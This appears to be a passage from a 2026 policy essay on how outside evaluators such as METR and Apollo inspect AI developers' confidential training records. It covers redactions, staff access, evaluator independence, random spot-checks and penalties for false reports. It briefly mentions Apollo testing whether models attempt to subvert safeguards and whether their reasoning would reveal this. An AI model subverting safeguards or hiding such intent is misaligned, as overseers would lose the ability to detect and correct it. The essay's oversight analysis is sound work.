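At OpenAI, each team gets what its evaluation needs. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. Apollo's task still bears directly on training details, because it will assess whether training encouraged models to subvert safeguards, which nobody could properly assess from a system card. Apollo will also assess whether strong tests can provoke such behaviour, whether models have attempted it inside OpenAI, and whether their reasoning would reveal it.

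Another useful rule bars Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

### Can confidential files hide a problem from the public?

METR's study of Anthropic shows how much the public may have to take on trust. METR found that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Part of the evidence came from unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still have argued that the pace hadn't changed.

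METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He accepted that the redactions make it "harder for others to check METR's work", in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces.

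METR responded by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The table is much better than an unexplained gap because readers can see which conclusions rest on hidden evidence. It also improves on METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which noted that an earlier Anthropic report relied heavily on non-public evidence but didn't assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

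But a list of redactions doesn't let anyone test the conclusion. METR acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that the public had to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal. Letting a second, independent team examine the same files would help. Developers could also release the redacted details after a year or two, when competitors would have less use for them.

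### Does anyone have time to read the files?

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs argues that the comparison counts against Anthropic, because big banks get whole teams of examiners and METR sent six people. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up. Krell may have an interest in larger audits because his company works in security, but his point about the volume of work is reasonable.

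Kolt and colleagues want officials who receive training details to have the technical knowledge to understand them, the security to protect them and the legal power to act on them. They say governments will need to develop this new capacity. One way to make that easier is to send information about biology or cybersecurity to agencies that already have experts in those fields.

Inspectors also don't need to check every claim. Suppose a developer's file makes 500 claims and 10% of them are false. An inspector who thoroughly checks 30 at random has about a 96% chance of finding at least one false claim. If only 1% are false, the chance falls to about 27%. Random checks are therefore a good way to expose an unreliable file, but they can easily miss a single lie, so inspectors should always check the few claims on which the safety argument depends.

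### How independent are the evaluators?

According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Accenture, the consulting firm Anthropic chose first, is a doubtful fit for this standard. Anthropic will pay Accenture for its work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, but it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. In an open letter reported by Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

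Anthropic has acknowledged part of the problem. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that the company thinks pooled or government funding would be better. With pooled funding, all developers would pay into one fund and somebody else would assign the evaluators, so no developer could reward a favorable report with another contract.

METR is funded by donations and accepts no fees for its evaluations, but it receives free access to models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. It depends on companies for that access. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, and Reuters reported that both had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, although Anthropic later became more flexible. An evaluator that expects to need access again may soften its criticism even if it is never paid.

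Evaluators depend on employees too, because records often make sense only once someone explains them. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), but OpenAI disputes this. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Clear rules about what staff may tell evaluators would protect both the company's secrets and the people who answer questions.

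### What would make a false statement costly?

A law against false statements deters a developer only if it might be caught. Under the EU's rules, a company with an annual turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. If it thinks there is a 2% chance of discovery, the expected fine is at most €30 million, which may be less than it expects to lose by admitting a serious fault. If record-keeping and inspections raise the chance to 30%, the maximum expected fine rises to €450 million.

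Developers should have to keep records of data, reward code, grader inputs and training errors for years, even for runs they abandoned. Missing records should count against a developer, since it could otherwise escape a penalty by deleting them. A named manager could also confirm in writing that the records are complete, which would make it harder for the company to blame a gap on a misunderstanding.

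Penalties can also discourage honest reports if every admission leads to a lawsuit. Kolt and colleagues suggest punishing negligent or deliberate misreporting while giving companies some legal protection for what they report. A developer that found its graders were reading the chain of thought would then be safer reporting the error than concealing it.
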